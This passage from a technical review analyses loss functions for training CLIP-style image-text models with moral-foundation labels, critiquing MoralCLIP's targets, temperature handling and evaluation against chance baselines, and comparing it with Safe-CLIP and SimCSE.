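$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_k\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

If every pair has a label of its own, $P(i)$ contains only $i$, and the formula turns back into CLIP's.

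Yang and colleagues compared a model trained on 14 million captioned images with a UniCL model trained half on data from that set and half on images with class labels. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.1% to 36.4% with UniCL, even though they had removed ImageNet's 1,000 test classes from the labelled half. Average linear-probe accuracy on 18 datasets rose from 72.7% to 80.0%.

These labels named objects, however, and the text for a labelled image was its class name in a sentence frame, so every picture of a husky matched "a photo of a husky". *The Role of Natural Language Understanding in Multimodal Video-Based Dengue Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same kind of loss where many video frames share one prompt. With moral labels and full captions, the loss would treat "a footballer carries an injured teammate" as a correct caption for the nurse.

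The loss also depends on whether the average over positives is taken outside or inside the logarithm. UniCL takes it outside, with a separate logarithm for each positive, so training pushes each picture's probability to spread across all of them. With the average inside, the loss depends only on the positives' total probability, so it can be low even when a picture's own caption gets all of it. Khosla and colleagues reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the average outside and 67.4% with it inside. The inside version might still suit moral labels because it lets each picture stay matched to its own caption, but the model might also learn the label poorly.

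In large batches, sharing the target among all positives also leaves little for a picture's own caption. If a tenth of the pairs in a batch of 32,768 show care, each of those pictures has about 3,277 positives, and its own caption gets 0.03% of the target. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls this dilution, because the pull towards each positive weakens as the number of positives grows.

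UniCL gives each pair one label, but pair B has two. *Improving Multi-Label Contrastive Learning by Leveraging Label Distribution* (2025) sets out two rules for such cases. Under the "ALL" rule, two items match only if their label sets are identical, so no two pairs in the example batch match, and the loss is the same as plain CLIP's. Under the "ANY" rule, one shared label is enough, so A and B match.

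The loss also needs a rule for pictures without labels. If "no label" counts as a class, training pulls a picture of a bicycle towards every other unlabelled picture, including bowls of lemons and empty car parks. UniCL avoids this by giving each captioned picture without a class label its own unique label.

### Graded targets

The ANY rule treats a partial overlap as a full match. A graded target can instead use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two items share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. A and B share one label out of two, so their index is 1/2. D has no labels, so the formula gives 0/0 for D with itself, and the researcher has to set the value to 1 because picture D matches its caption.

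All these choices can be written as a target matrix $T$. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that picture $i$ should give to caption $j$, each row adds up to 1, and the loss for picture $i$ is $-\sum_j T_{ij}\log p_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the model's current probability. For pairs A to D in order, the three matrices are

$$T_{\text{CLIP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad T_{\text{shared}}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad T_{\text{graded}}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23&\tfrac13&0&0\\\tfrac13&\tfrac23&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

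Plain CLIP pulls each picture only towards its own caption. The shared-label and graded targets can also pull picture A towards caption B, and picture B towards caption A. All three targets pull pictures C and D only towards their own captions.

The strength of each pull or push is proportional to the difference between the target and the current probability. Suppose picture A has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with caption B, and 0.10 with the other two. At a temperature of 0.07, training acts on picture A as follows:

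| Caption | Current probability | Plain CLIP | Shared labels | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (its own) | 0.74 | pull 0.26 | push 0.24 | push 0.07 |
| B | 0.18 | push 0.18 | pull 0.32 | pull 0.16 |
| C | 0.04 | push 0.04 | push 0.04 | push 0.04 |
| D | 0.04 | push 0.04 | push 0.04 | push 0.04 |

Under shared-label targets, training pushes the nurse image away from its own caption, because that caption already has more than the half of the probability that the target assigns it. Graded targets have the same effect, but it is weaker.

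Targets can also come from a similarity score between items. Sobal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *X-Sample Contrastive Loss*, measured the similarity $G_{ij}$ of two images by comparing their captions with a text encoder, then turned these scores into targets with a softmax:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{e^{G_{ij}/\tau_s}}{\sum_k e^{G_{ik}/\tau_s}}$$

The target temperature $\tau_s$ is separate from the temperature of the loss, and it strongly affects the targets. With the Jaccard indices of the example batch, a $\tau_s$ of 0.1 gives picture A targets of 0.993 for its own caption and 0.007 for caption B, which is nearly plain CLIP. A $\tau_s$ of 0.5 gives 0.61 and 0.22, but also 0.08 each for the captions of the kicked dog and the bicycle.

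Sobal and colleagues' image encoder reached 75.6% on ImageNet, against 74.3% for supervised contrastive learning and 63.4% for a contrastive method without labels. Their method beat CLIP by 17.2 points when both trained on 3 million captioned pictures, but by only 0.6 points with 12 million. Graded targets may therefore help most with small datasets, and datasets with moral labels are small. However, Sobal and colleagues graded similarity of content rather than moral similarity.

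A graded target can cancel a pair's training signal in SigLIP's loss, where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. *Contrastive Learning for Multi Label ECG Classification* (2026) applies this loss to heart recordings and their written findings, and replaces the identity matrix with Jaccard indices, so $z_{ij}$ becomes twice the index minus 1. An index of 1/2 then gives $z_{ij}=0$, and the term is log 2 however similar the embeddings are. The loss would neither pull pairs A and B together nor push them apart. It would have to weight the "match" and "mismatch" terms by one half each to pull the two pairs towards a match probability of 1/2.

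Jaccard indices also don't represent opposites. Care and harm have an index of 0, and so do care and no label, so the nurse has the same target similarity to the bicycle as to the man kicking the dog. A continuous label avoids this. If the average moral valence is 4.5 for the nurse (A), 3.0 for the bicycle (D) and 1.6 for the man kicking the dog (C), a similarity of $1-|m_i-m_j|/4$ gives 0.63 for A and D and 0.28 for A and C, which places the bicycle between the other two. But valence alone doesn't distinguish care from loyalty.

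### Adding a second term to the loss

Instead of changing CLIP's targets, a researcher can leave its loss intact and add a term that fits cosines to label similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(x_i\cdot y_j-g_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the target similarity and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the labels. Condez and colleagues trained MoralCLIP with a term of this kind, using Jaccard indices rescaled from −1 to 1. The method tends to organise the embedding space by the attribute, because it acts directly on distances.

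CLIP's softmax depends only on differences between cosines, but a squared error depends on their actual values, so the added term also acts on the gap between images and texts. The squared error's targets can also be impossible to meet. If every pair without a shared label has a target of −1, the vectors for care, harm and the bicycle would each have to point in the opposite direction from the other two, which is impossible. A target of 1 for identical labels means that a picture of a nurse and a caption about a food bank should have the same vector.

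A similar term can use prompts to fit the cosines to human ratings. *WP-CLIP* (2025) does this for five of the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin's principles of artistic style, which unmodified CLIP captured poorly. It compares each painting with two prompts of opposite meaning and minimises the squared error between the resulting score and a human rating. This should make it possible to score the attribute with those prompts, but the squared error does nothing to preserve the match between paintings and ordinary captions.

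Another possible addition is a classification head, a small classifier that predicts the labels from the image embedding during training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the head assigns to the correct label of picture $i$. With several labels per picture, each label gets its own term. This tends to make the attribute readable, but the text encoder never sees the labels.

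Yang and colleagues trained one model with a classification loss on labelled images and CLIP's loss on captioned ones, and another with UniCL on the same data. When the labelled images included ImageNet's test classes, linear probes scored an average of 82.0% on both models, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 40.9% with the classification head and 70.5% with UniCL. Training with the classification head had produced useful image features but hadn't connected them to the class names. A head trained on moral labels could likewise help a probe find cruelty in pictures without making the prompt "cruelty" work any better.

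### Training only part of the model

All of these losses can also train a small addition to a frozen model, called an adapter or a projection. The simplest is a matrix $W$ that maps each image vector $x_i$ to $Wx_i$, followed by normalisation. *Enhancing Facial Expression Recognition through Dual-Direction Attention Mixed Feature Networks and CLIP* (2025) freezes both CLIP encoders, puts two layers of 512 units on top of the image encoder, and trains those layers with a contrastive loss against text prompts.

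This works only if the frozen vectors already contain the attribute. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) looks for a single direction in the embedding space that orders pictures by their ratings. For aesthetic ratings of photographs, a direction in frozen CLIP vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.71 with human scores, while fine-tuning the encoder reached 0.70. For ratings on a dataset of ordinary image distortions, the frozen vectors reached 0.79 and fine-tuning reached 0.89. Captions seldom mention such distortions, which may be why CLIP keeps less information about them.

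The aesthetic score that *Personalize at Test Time* uses is also a prediction head on CLIP's image embedding. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) finds that CLIP's features follow average aesthetic judgements far better than features from encoders trained on ImageNet's class labels, though every encoder tested did worst on fashion. It also notes that a head trained on ratings learns how the raters used the scale, which a text prompt cannot provide. For moral labels, a probe on the frozen encoder is a first test that needs little compute. If the probe predicts the ratings about as well as people agree with one another, fine-tuning the encoder can't make the labels much easier to read from the embedding, though it could still change which pictures are neighbours.

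Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, falls between a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning. It freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of about 1.05 million. Training fewer numbers limits how the model can change, but attempts to make CLIP safer have shown that it does not guarantee the model keeps its knowledge of content.

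### Redirecting one kind of content

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) aims to make CLIP ignore violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe material. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones in 20 categories, including cruelty, theft and nudity, then used an image generator to illustrate the unsafe captions. This gave them 165,000 sets, each containing a safe picture $v$, its caption $t$, an unsafe picture $v^*$ and its caption $t^*$.

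They then fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder $V$ and text encoder $T$ with LoRA, alongside frozen copies of the originals, $V_0$ and $T_0$. One part of the loss moves unsafe items to where the original model put their safe counterparts, and another keeps safe items where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{redirect}}=-\cos(V(v^*),V_0(v))-\cos(T(t^*),T_0(t))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}=-\cos(V(v),V_0(v))-\cos(T(t),T_0(t))$$

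Two contrastive terms do the same between pictures and texts. The first matches unsafe pictures with safe captions and unsafe captions with safe pictures. The second matches safe pictures with their own captions.

In the example batch, this would move the man kicking a dog to the position of, say, a man walking a dog. Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe pictures. The safe counterpart came first in 2.0% of searches with CLIP and 8.0% with Safe-CLIP. For searches from unsafe pictures to safe captions, the rate rose from 4.5% with CLIP to 19.1% with Safe-CLIP. Without the redirection terms, Safe-CLIP's rates were 1.6% and 6.1%, respectively.

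Redirection suits a filter, but it removes a moral distinction from the space. If kicking a dog and walking a dog have the same vector, no probe can separate them. Condez and colleagues therefore call the approach counterproductive for moral classification.

Safe-CLIP's targets can also be poor. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a gun on a table next to a child, which is paired with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. A caption about a child at a table with some food would have been closer. If that closer caption is in the same batch, Safe-CLIP's contrastive term pushes the unsafe picture away from it.

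### How label training erases content

Plain CLIP separates every pair from every other pair, while a label loss merges pairs that share a label, so a model cannot fully do both. If the model assigns equal probability to captions A and B for picture A, as the shared-label matrix requires, it can no longer identify which caption describes the nurse.

Combining the two losses gives a compromise between them. Both use the same probabilities, so giving the label loss a weight of $\lambda$ is equivalent to mixing the two target matrices. With shared-label targets and $\lambda=0.2$, picture A's targets are 0.9 for its own caption and 0.1 for caption B. The nurse's own caption should then still have by far the highest probability, and the footballer's should be well above the other two.

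Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much weight is too much for image-only encoders. In a class collapse, all pictures with the same label end up at one point. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the term that separates individual pictures, so that the label term has weight $1-\alpha$. With $m$ equally large classes and many pictures in each, the loss avoids collapse if

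$$\alpha>\frac{m}{m-1+e^{m/((m-1)\tau)}}$$

For 10 classes, $\alpha$ has to exceed 0.80 to avoid complete collapse at a temperature of 0.9, and 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1, almost any positive value is enough. If the result carries over to image-text pairs, models with CLIP's low temperatures should avoid complete collapse easily.

They can still lose most of the differences within a class. Lee and colleagues trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 0.1 and tested them with linear probes on 11 other datasets. Within-class variance, the average squared distance of pictures from the centre of their class, cannot exceed 1 here.

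| Weight of the label term | Within-class variance | Average accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 63.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 1 | 0.014 | 68.00% |

The model trained with half the weight on labels was the most accurate, although this weighting removed 84% of the variance. Training on labels alone also beat training without them. But the labels named objects and the tests mostly involved recognising objects or scenes, so learning the labels prepared the models for the tests. A label such as "care" groups nurses with footballers, and there is little reason to expect it to help a model recognise either. The best weight for a moral label may well be lower than one half.

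When training stops may also matter. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) shows in a theoretical model that an encoder trained with a supervised contrastive loss learns differences within a class early and later unlearns them. Researchers should therefore check content accuracy throughout training, since the best checkpoint may not be the last.

### Measuring and limiting the loss

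The basic test runs the same retrieval and zero-shot classification tasks before and after label training. It also needs a control model, fine-tuned on the same pictures and captions without the label loss, because any fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can reduce general accuracy. Yousaf and colleagues trained such a control for Safe-CLIP:

| Model | Safe caption finds its picture first | Unsafe caption finds the safe picture first | Zero-shot accuracy, average of 11 datasets |
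|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.8% | 2.8% | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 54.5% | 2.0% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 49.1% | 14.5% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 52.0% | 27.9% | 60.2% |

Safe-CLIP lost 22.1 points of zero-shot accuracy. The control without redirection lost 7.0 points, so redirection accounts for about 15. However, Safe-CLIP finds the right picture for a safe caption more often than CLIP does, because the test captions came from the same collection as the training captions and fine-tuning had adapted the model to them. Someone who ran only that retrieval test would conclude that the model had improved, so at least some of the tests should use pictures unlike the training set.

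SafeR-CLIP's row is also of interest because it regained 8.0 points while redirecting unsafe captions better. Yousaf and colleagues made three changes. They gave each unsafe item the closest safe caption in the dataset as its target, pushed it away only from its own unsafe counterpart and not from the rest of the batch, and began training with the pairs that needed the smallest moves. The first change could be applied directly to moral labels. Training could pull the picture of the nurse towards other pictures of people helping children before pulling it towards one of a food bank.

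A gentler option is to stop pushing related pairs apart without pulling them together. In the example batch, the program would leave caption B out of the comparison for picture A, so picture A would only have to match its own caption more closely than C and D. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Visual Affective Gap*, use this idea for emotion. They trained image encoders on social media posts, whose text may fit the picture's content but not its mood, or the reverse. When a post matched in only one of these respects, they left out comparisons with other posts that probably matched better in the other. They kept the text encoder, which had already been trained on sentiment, frozen. They found consistent improvements with four pretrained image encoders on six emotion-recognition benchmarks.

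The safest option is to keep the two kinds of similarity in separate vectors. Khosla and colleagues compute their loss on the output of a small projection network and discard that network after training, so the label loss never acts directly on the embedding they use. A researcher who freezes the encoder can instead keep the projection network and store both the original and projected vectors for each picture. Searches for a nurse would use the original vector and be as accurate as before, while searches for acts of care would use the projected one.

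## MoralCLIP: how it was trained and what it achieved

MoralCLIP is so far the only published model that adds Moral Foundations labels to CLIP's contrastive training. Condez and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of both encoders in a pretrained CLIP on their 15,000 labelled image-caption pairs. They wanted a space in which "moral dimensions take precedence over purely semantic relationships". In such a space, a search that starts from a photograph of a nurse bandaging a knee should return other acts of care, whatever they look like. Condez and colleagues presented the model in the Brave New Ideas track of the ACM Multimedia conference in Dublin in October 2025.

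### The loss and its targets

The total loss is a weighted sum of CLIP's own loss and a squared-error term that compares each picture with the captions of the other pairs in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{x_i\cdot y_j}{\tau}-g_{ij}\right)^2,\qquad g_{ij}=2\,\frac{|M_i\cap M_j|}{|M_i\cup M_j|}-1$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of moral labels on pair $i$. The fraction in $g_{ij}$ is the Jaccard index, which the formula rescales to run from −1 (no label in common) to 1 (identical labels). The sum runs over mismatched pairs because Condez and colleagues write that they leave out comparisons between a picture and its own caption, where the labels always agree. Their published formula sums over a single index, so read literally it includes only those comparisons.

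In the batch with the nurse (A, care), the footballer (B, care and loyalty), the man kicking a dog (C, harm) and the bicycle (D, no label), the targets are:

| Picture | Caption A | Caption B | Caption C | Caption D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left out | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | left out | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | left out | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | left out |

The nurse and the footballer have an index of 1/2, so their target is 0. Every other combination gets −1.

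If a bowl of lemons were in the same batch as the bicycle, the formula would compare two empty label sets, and 0/0 is undefined. Condez and colleagues do not mention this case, although it must come up in every batch. All 1,997 LAION pictures are neutral, and the label counts suggest that about a third of the SMID pictures are too. A batch of 64 would then contain around 12 unlabelled pictures, and about 150 of its 4,032 mismatched pairs would have undefined targets.

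There are at least three ways to fill the hole, and they lead to different spaces:

| Convention | Care with care and loyalty | Care with harm | Care with no label | No label with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sets have an overlap of 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Neither" counts as one label | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| "Neutral" counts as a label on each foundation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

A program follows the first convention if it adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This pushes the bicycle and the lemons apart as hard as the nurse and the man kicking a dog. The second convention pulls all neutral pictures together. Under the third, each picture has five labels, and the pictures of the nurse and the man kicking a dog share four of them, because neither involves fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. Condez and colleagues describe the labels as virtue, neutral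 or vice "for each one" of the foundations, which fits the third convention, but their table of label counts has a single "Neither" column, which fits the second.

### A ceiling of 0.07

The moral term divides each cosine by the temperature, which Condez and colleagues list as 0.07, but it doesn't divide the target $g_{ij}$. The squared error is zero when $x_i\cdot y_j/\tau=g_{ij}$, which means the cosine must equal $\tau g_{ij}$. Since $g_{ij}$ never exceeds 1, that cosine is only 0.07 even when a picture and another pair's caption have identical labels.

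| Labels | Target | Cosine the term asks for | Angle | Squared error at a cosine of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.07 | 86° | 3.4 |
| Half shared | 0 | 0 | 90° | 8.2 |
| None shared | −1 | −0.07 | 94° | 14.9 |

If the nurse and a caption about a food bank start with a cosine of 0.20, the moral term pushes them apart, although both show care. It pushes the nurse and the kicked dog apart harder. The nurse correctly ends up closer to the food bank than to the kicked dog, but all mismatched pictures and captions end up with a cosine near 0.

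In the retrieval examples, CLIP's cosines between pictures and texts lie between 0.2 and 0.5, while MoralCLIP's all lie between 0 and 0.1. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) measured average cosines of 0.38 to 0.47 between pictures and their own captions on five datasets under ordinary CLIP training. Condez and colleagues suggest that MoralCLIP's values are low because the model may favour abstract ethical content over literal correspondence, and because the captions inherited their labels from pictures, so the text encoder learned morality only indirectly. Either may contribute, but the arithmetic already predicts values of this size without them.

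The modality gap is another possible explanation for MoralCLIP's low cosines, since *Mind the Gap* reports that the temperature influences the gap's size. But plain CLIP also has the gap, and its cosines are several times higher. The moral term probably widens the gap, since the easiest way to push every mismatched picture and caption towards a right angle is to move all the pictures away from all the captions.

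Retraining the model without dividing by the temperature in the moral term would help settle the matter by showing whether the cosines rise. Another useful check would be to measure the cosine between each picture and its own caption, which should be well above 0.07 because the moral term leaves it alone. The similarities between two texts already fit the arithmetic, since the loss never compares texts with each other directly and Condez and colleagues describe those scores as notably high. Reading the code would be the fastest way to find out, but in March 2026 the project page still listed usage as "Coming Soon" and said that Condez and colleagues would release code and models.

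The division also makes the targets easier to meet. Without it, no vectors could satisfy the targets of −1 between care, harm and the bicycle. Cosines of 0.07 and −0.07 are possible, even for vectors that also encode content. For example, each vector could have three parts at right angles to one another, with squared lengths that add up to 1: 0.14 for its moral group, 0.07 for whether it is a picture or a text (with opposite signs for the two), and 0.79 for content, which a picture shares only with its own caption. A picture and another pair's caption then have a cosine of 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.07 if they belong to the same group and −0.07 if they don't. A picture and its own caption have a cosine of 0.07 + 0.79 = 0.86. A real model with 512 dimensions cannot give every picture its own content direction, but the example shows that the published loss does not require the model to discard information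 about what pictures show.

### Training the variants

All the models that Condez and colleagues trained use the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, whose image encoder splits each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on a single graphics card, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. They held back 5% of the pairs for validation and another 5% for testing.

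They trained each of four variants twice, once with the moral term and once with only CLIP's ordinary loss:

- *Normal* uses the pictures and captions as they are.
- *Augmented* adds four altered versions of each picture, for example flipped, cropped, blurred or rotated by up to 15 degrees, and gives each version a different caption of the same picture.
- *Mild swapping* starts from the augmented version and exchanges pictures or captions between pairs with matching moral labels. It applies to 75% of the dataset, with at most 500 swaps per moral group.
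- *Strong swapping* does the same without the limit, so common labels take part more often.

After a swap, the picture of the nurse might have the caption "a volunteer hands out soup". Condez and colleagues hoped this would teach the model what different acts of care have in common.

MoralCLIP tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for λ, the weight of the moral term, and kept the combination of weight and epoch that did best on the SMID part of the validation set. The chosen weight was 0.4 for the augmented variant and 0.5 for the other three. Since 0.5 was the highest value tried, a larger weight might have raised the moral scores further. Selection used only moral metrics, so it would not have rejected a weight for damaging ordinary search.

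### Three scores

The main score is mean average precision (MAP). For each query, the program ranks all other items by cosine similarity and counts an item as relevant if it shares at least one moral label with the query. At each relevant item, it calculates the fraction of items up to and including that one that are relevant. The average of these fractions is the query's average precision. For example, if the relevant items in a ranking of five are 1st, 3rd and 4th, the fractions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.81. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries, given here as a percentage.

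Discriminative power is the average similarity of items that share a label divided by the average similarity of items that don't. A value of 1 means the labels make no difference. The silhouette score uses only three groups: virtue, vice and neutral. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and 0 for groups that overlap completely.

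Condez and colleagues computed all three on the SMID part of the test set, which at 5% of 2,401 comes to about 120 pictures:

| Model | Image MAP | Text MAP | Image to text MAP | Text to image MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.06 | 38.73 | 39.82 | 39.85 |
| Safe-CLIP | 43.91 | 39.19 | 40.51 | 40.97 |
| *Without the moral term* | | | | |
| Normal | 43.00 | 41.07 | 41.53 | 41.26 |
| Augmented | 42.39 | 41.00 | 41.29 | 41.13 |
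| Mild swapping | 51.10 | 45.82 | 49.14 | 50.95 |
| Strong swapping | 53.77 | 46.34 | 50.81 | 50.97 |
| *With the moral term (MoralCLIP)* | | | | |
| Normal | 65.51 | 58.61 | 63.88 | 65.73 |
| Augmented | 71.68 | 61.77 | 64.37 | 66.83 |
| Mild swapping | 68.23 | 57.00 | 62.16 | 63.24 |
| Strong swapping | 66.13 | 56.40 | 61.02 | 62.31 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two augmented models, which were trained on the same pictures, captions and alterations and differ only in the moral term. Adding the term raised image MAP from 42.39 to 71.68 and text MAP from 41.00 to 61.77. The standard errors are about 1 point for the models without the term and 2 for those with it, so chance in the choice of test pictures can't explain such large gains. Chance could explain some of the differences among the four MoralCLIP variants, such as the 3.45 points between augmentation and mild swapping.

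Condez and colleagues also conclude that training on morally charged pictures without labels helps, because it raised image-to-text MAP from 39.82 to 41.53. This is weak evidence, since the gain is under two points with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9, and Safe-CLIP scored higher on images without being trained on these pictures.

Without the moral term, swapping produced a much larger gain, raising the score from 42.39 to 53.77. The paper describes these models as implicitly supervised, but swapping pictures within a moral group requires the labels. When the nurse's picture appears with a caption about soup, CLIP's loss treats that caption as a correct match, much as UniCL's loss would if both pairs had the label "care". The gain therefore comes from a second way of using the labels. With the moral term, swapping lowered the scores, presumably because it added no new information about the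 labels and made the captions match their pictures less well.

Safe-CLIP's low score is hard to interpret. Condez and colleagues suggest that redirecting unsafe content removed moral distinctions, which is plausible given how Safe-CLIP's training loss works. But the Safe-CLIP they tested is a larger model, and they give no score for the CLIP it was trained from, so the training may have removed moral structure or the original CLIP may have had just as little.

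The other two scores are less favourable than the claim of "remarkable gains across all metrics" suggests. On images, discriminative power rose from 1.051 for CLIP to 1.187 for augmented MoralCLIP. But on text, the normal model without the moral term reached 1.148, against 1.075 for augmented MoralCLIP, even though its text MAP was 20 points lower. Discriminative power is a ratio of average similarities, so it depends on their overall level. If the two averages are 0.50 and 0.45, the ratio is 1.11. If training lowers both by 0.25, the ratio rises to 1.25, although the ranking is unchanged. MAP is more reliable because it depends only on the ranking.

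The silhouette score for images rose from 0.013 to 0.107. A typical picture is now about 11% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group, so the groups still overlap heavily.

Text scored lower than images throughout. Condez and colleagues attribute this to stronger moral cues in images and to the limits of CLIP's text encoder. A simpler reason may be that a caption can leave out whatever led to the image's label, and no text encoder can recover what the caption omits.

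### What a random ranking would score

The MAP of a random ranking is roughly the share of items that are relevant, so it depends on how common the labels are. Condez and colleagues give label counts for the tenth of SMID on which they tested their classifier, which should be about 240 pictures:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 81 | 40 | 86 | 85 | 56 |
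| Vice | 53 | 29 | 31 | 30 | 46 |

Another 87 pictures have no moral label, which leaves about 153 that do. At least 86 of these have virtue labels, since that many are labelled for loyalty, and at least 53 have vice labels. Because the labelling rule never gives a picture both virtue and vice labels, the totals are between 86 and 100 for virtue and between 53 and 67 for vice.

Only pictures on the same side can share a label, and they usually do. For a labelled query, 28% to 35% of the other pictures are therefore relevant. In a pool of only 120 pictures, a random ranking scores two or three points above that share, because a relevant picture near the top raises the score a lot. If the MoralCLIP test pictures have similar labels, a random ranking of them would score about 31% to 38%.

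CLIP's 42.06 for images is thus only a little better than chance, and its 38.73 for text is close to chance. MoralCLIP's 71.68 is a little over half of the way from chance to a perfect score. If the evaluation had counted "neutral" as a label on each foundation, more than half of all pairs would have shared a label, and CLIP would have scored below chance. So the evaluation probably used one of the other two conventions for unlabelled pictures, though the training code may have treated them differently.

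### Good and bad, or five foundations

The same counts show that the score depends little on telling the foundations apart. A model that could only sort pictures into virtue, vice or neither, and ranked those on the query's side first in random order, would score above 80%, well ahead of MoralCLIP. On the virtue side, 86 of at most 100 pictures have the loyalty label, and on the vice side, 53 of at most 67 have the harm label. Whatever the exact split, these two labels alone make at least 82% of the same-side pictures relevant to an average query.

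Discriminative power has the same weakness, and the silhouette score doesn't measure foundations. Condez and colleagues also plot the embeddings in two dimensions, but the visible change is again that virtue separates from vice. Their numbers are good evidence that MoralCLIP's space is organised by approval and disapproval, but no evidence that it is organised by five foundations. A fairer test would be to search only among virtuous pictures and check whether a query with the purity label returns other purity pictures ahead of those without it. The counts suggest this is feasible, because the purity and fairness labels are each missing from many virtuous pictures.

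The test labels also come from the same rule as the training labels. The rule labels the football attack "betrayal", so a model gets a perfect score for placing this picture next to other bad scenes involving groups. The classifier that labelled most of the training set was also trained on SMID. A high MAP therefore means that MoralCLIP reproduces the rule on new photographs from the same collection. Pictures from another source, with labels chosen directly by people, would test whether it has learned more than the rule. The 200 pictures that the twelve students labelled could have served as a small test of this kind if they had been left out of training.

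### The handshake, and ordinary search

In one retrieval example, the query is an old black-and-white photograph of a handshake. CLIP returns other black-and-white pictures, which suggests that it responds more to the look of the photograph than to the gesture. MoralCLIP returns images of a person with a dog, people working together, two people in conversation and a pensive serviceman. Condez and colleagues read these as showing nurturance, cooperation, connection and respect. When they use the scene's caption as the query instead, CLIP again returns mostly black-and-white and historical images, apparently because the caption contains the word "historic".

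In other examples, MoralCLIP's results match the query on whether the scene is good or bad, and often keep its broad topic too. For a picture of synchronised swimming, it mostly returns descriptions of sports and recreation. For a caption about a woman helping a child, it returns examples of childcare, companionship and pet training, and for a text about urban decay, it returns images of destruction and contamination.

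However, none of the results the paper describes for the handshake query shows a handshake, so neither model did well at finding more handshakes. The paper gives no figures for how MoralCLIP handles such ordinary searches. It reports no test of whether an image still retrieves its own caption and no zero-shot accuracy on object classes, though it does mention a trade-off between literal correspondence and moral abstraction. Safe-CLIP's drop in zero-shot accuracy shows how much such fine-tuning can hurt performance. MoralCLIP has a better chance of preserving content because its loss keeps CLIP's own term at half the weight or more, but this would have to be measured.

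Condez and colleagues also conclude that moral understanding needs explicit guidance and does not emerge from general image-text training. Their results support this only as a claim about which pictures are close together in the embedding space, since Zhu and colleagues predict SMID ratings from the vectors of models trained without moral labels.

### The same comparison with tweets

*Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) had already compared contrastive training with and without moral labels, using only text. It used 35,108 English tweets on seven topics, including the Black Lives Matter movement, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Between three and eight people labelled each tweet with any of the ten virtues and vices, or as non-moral, and a majority vote determined the final labels.

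The researchers used SimCSE, a contrastive method for sentences. Without labels, SimCSE encodes the same sentence twice while randomly switching off parts of the network, treats the two results as a match, and uses other sentences as mismatches. With labels, it learns from triples of a tweet, a match and a mismatch. For a tweet labelled harm and betrayal, the match is another tweet with the same two labels. In half of the training data, the mismatch has the opposite labels, care and loyalty, and in the other half it has labels from different foundations, such as cheating and purity. The triples train the model to separate opposites as well as foundations, whereas MoralCLIP's targets treat both simply as a lack of overlap.

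For an independent test, Park and colleagues took words from a dictionary that lists typical vocabulary for each virtue and vice. They grouped the word vectors into clusters by distance and measured what share of the words belonged to the most common category in their cluster.

| Model | Share in the right category, 10 clusters | Number of clusters that fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf SimCSE | 0.56 | 2 |
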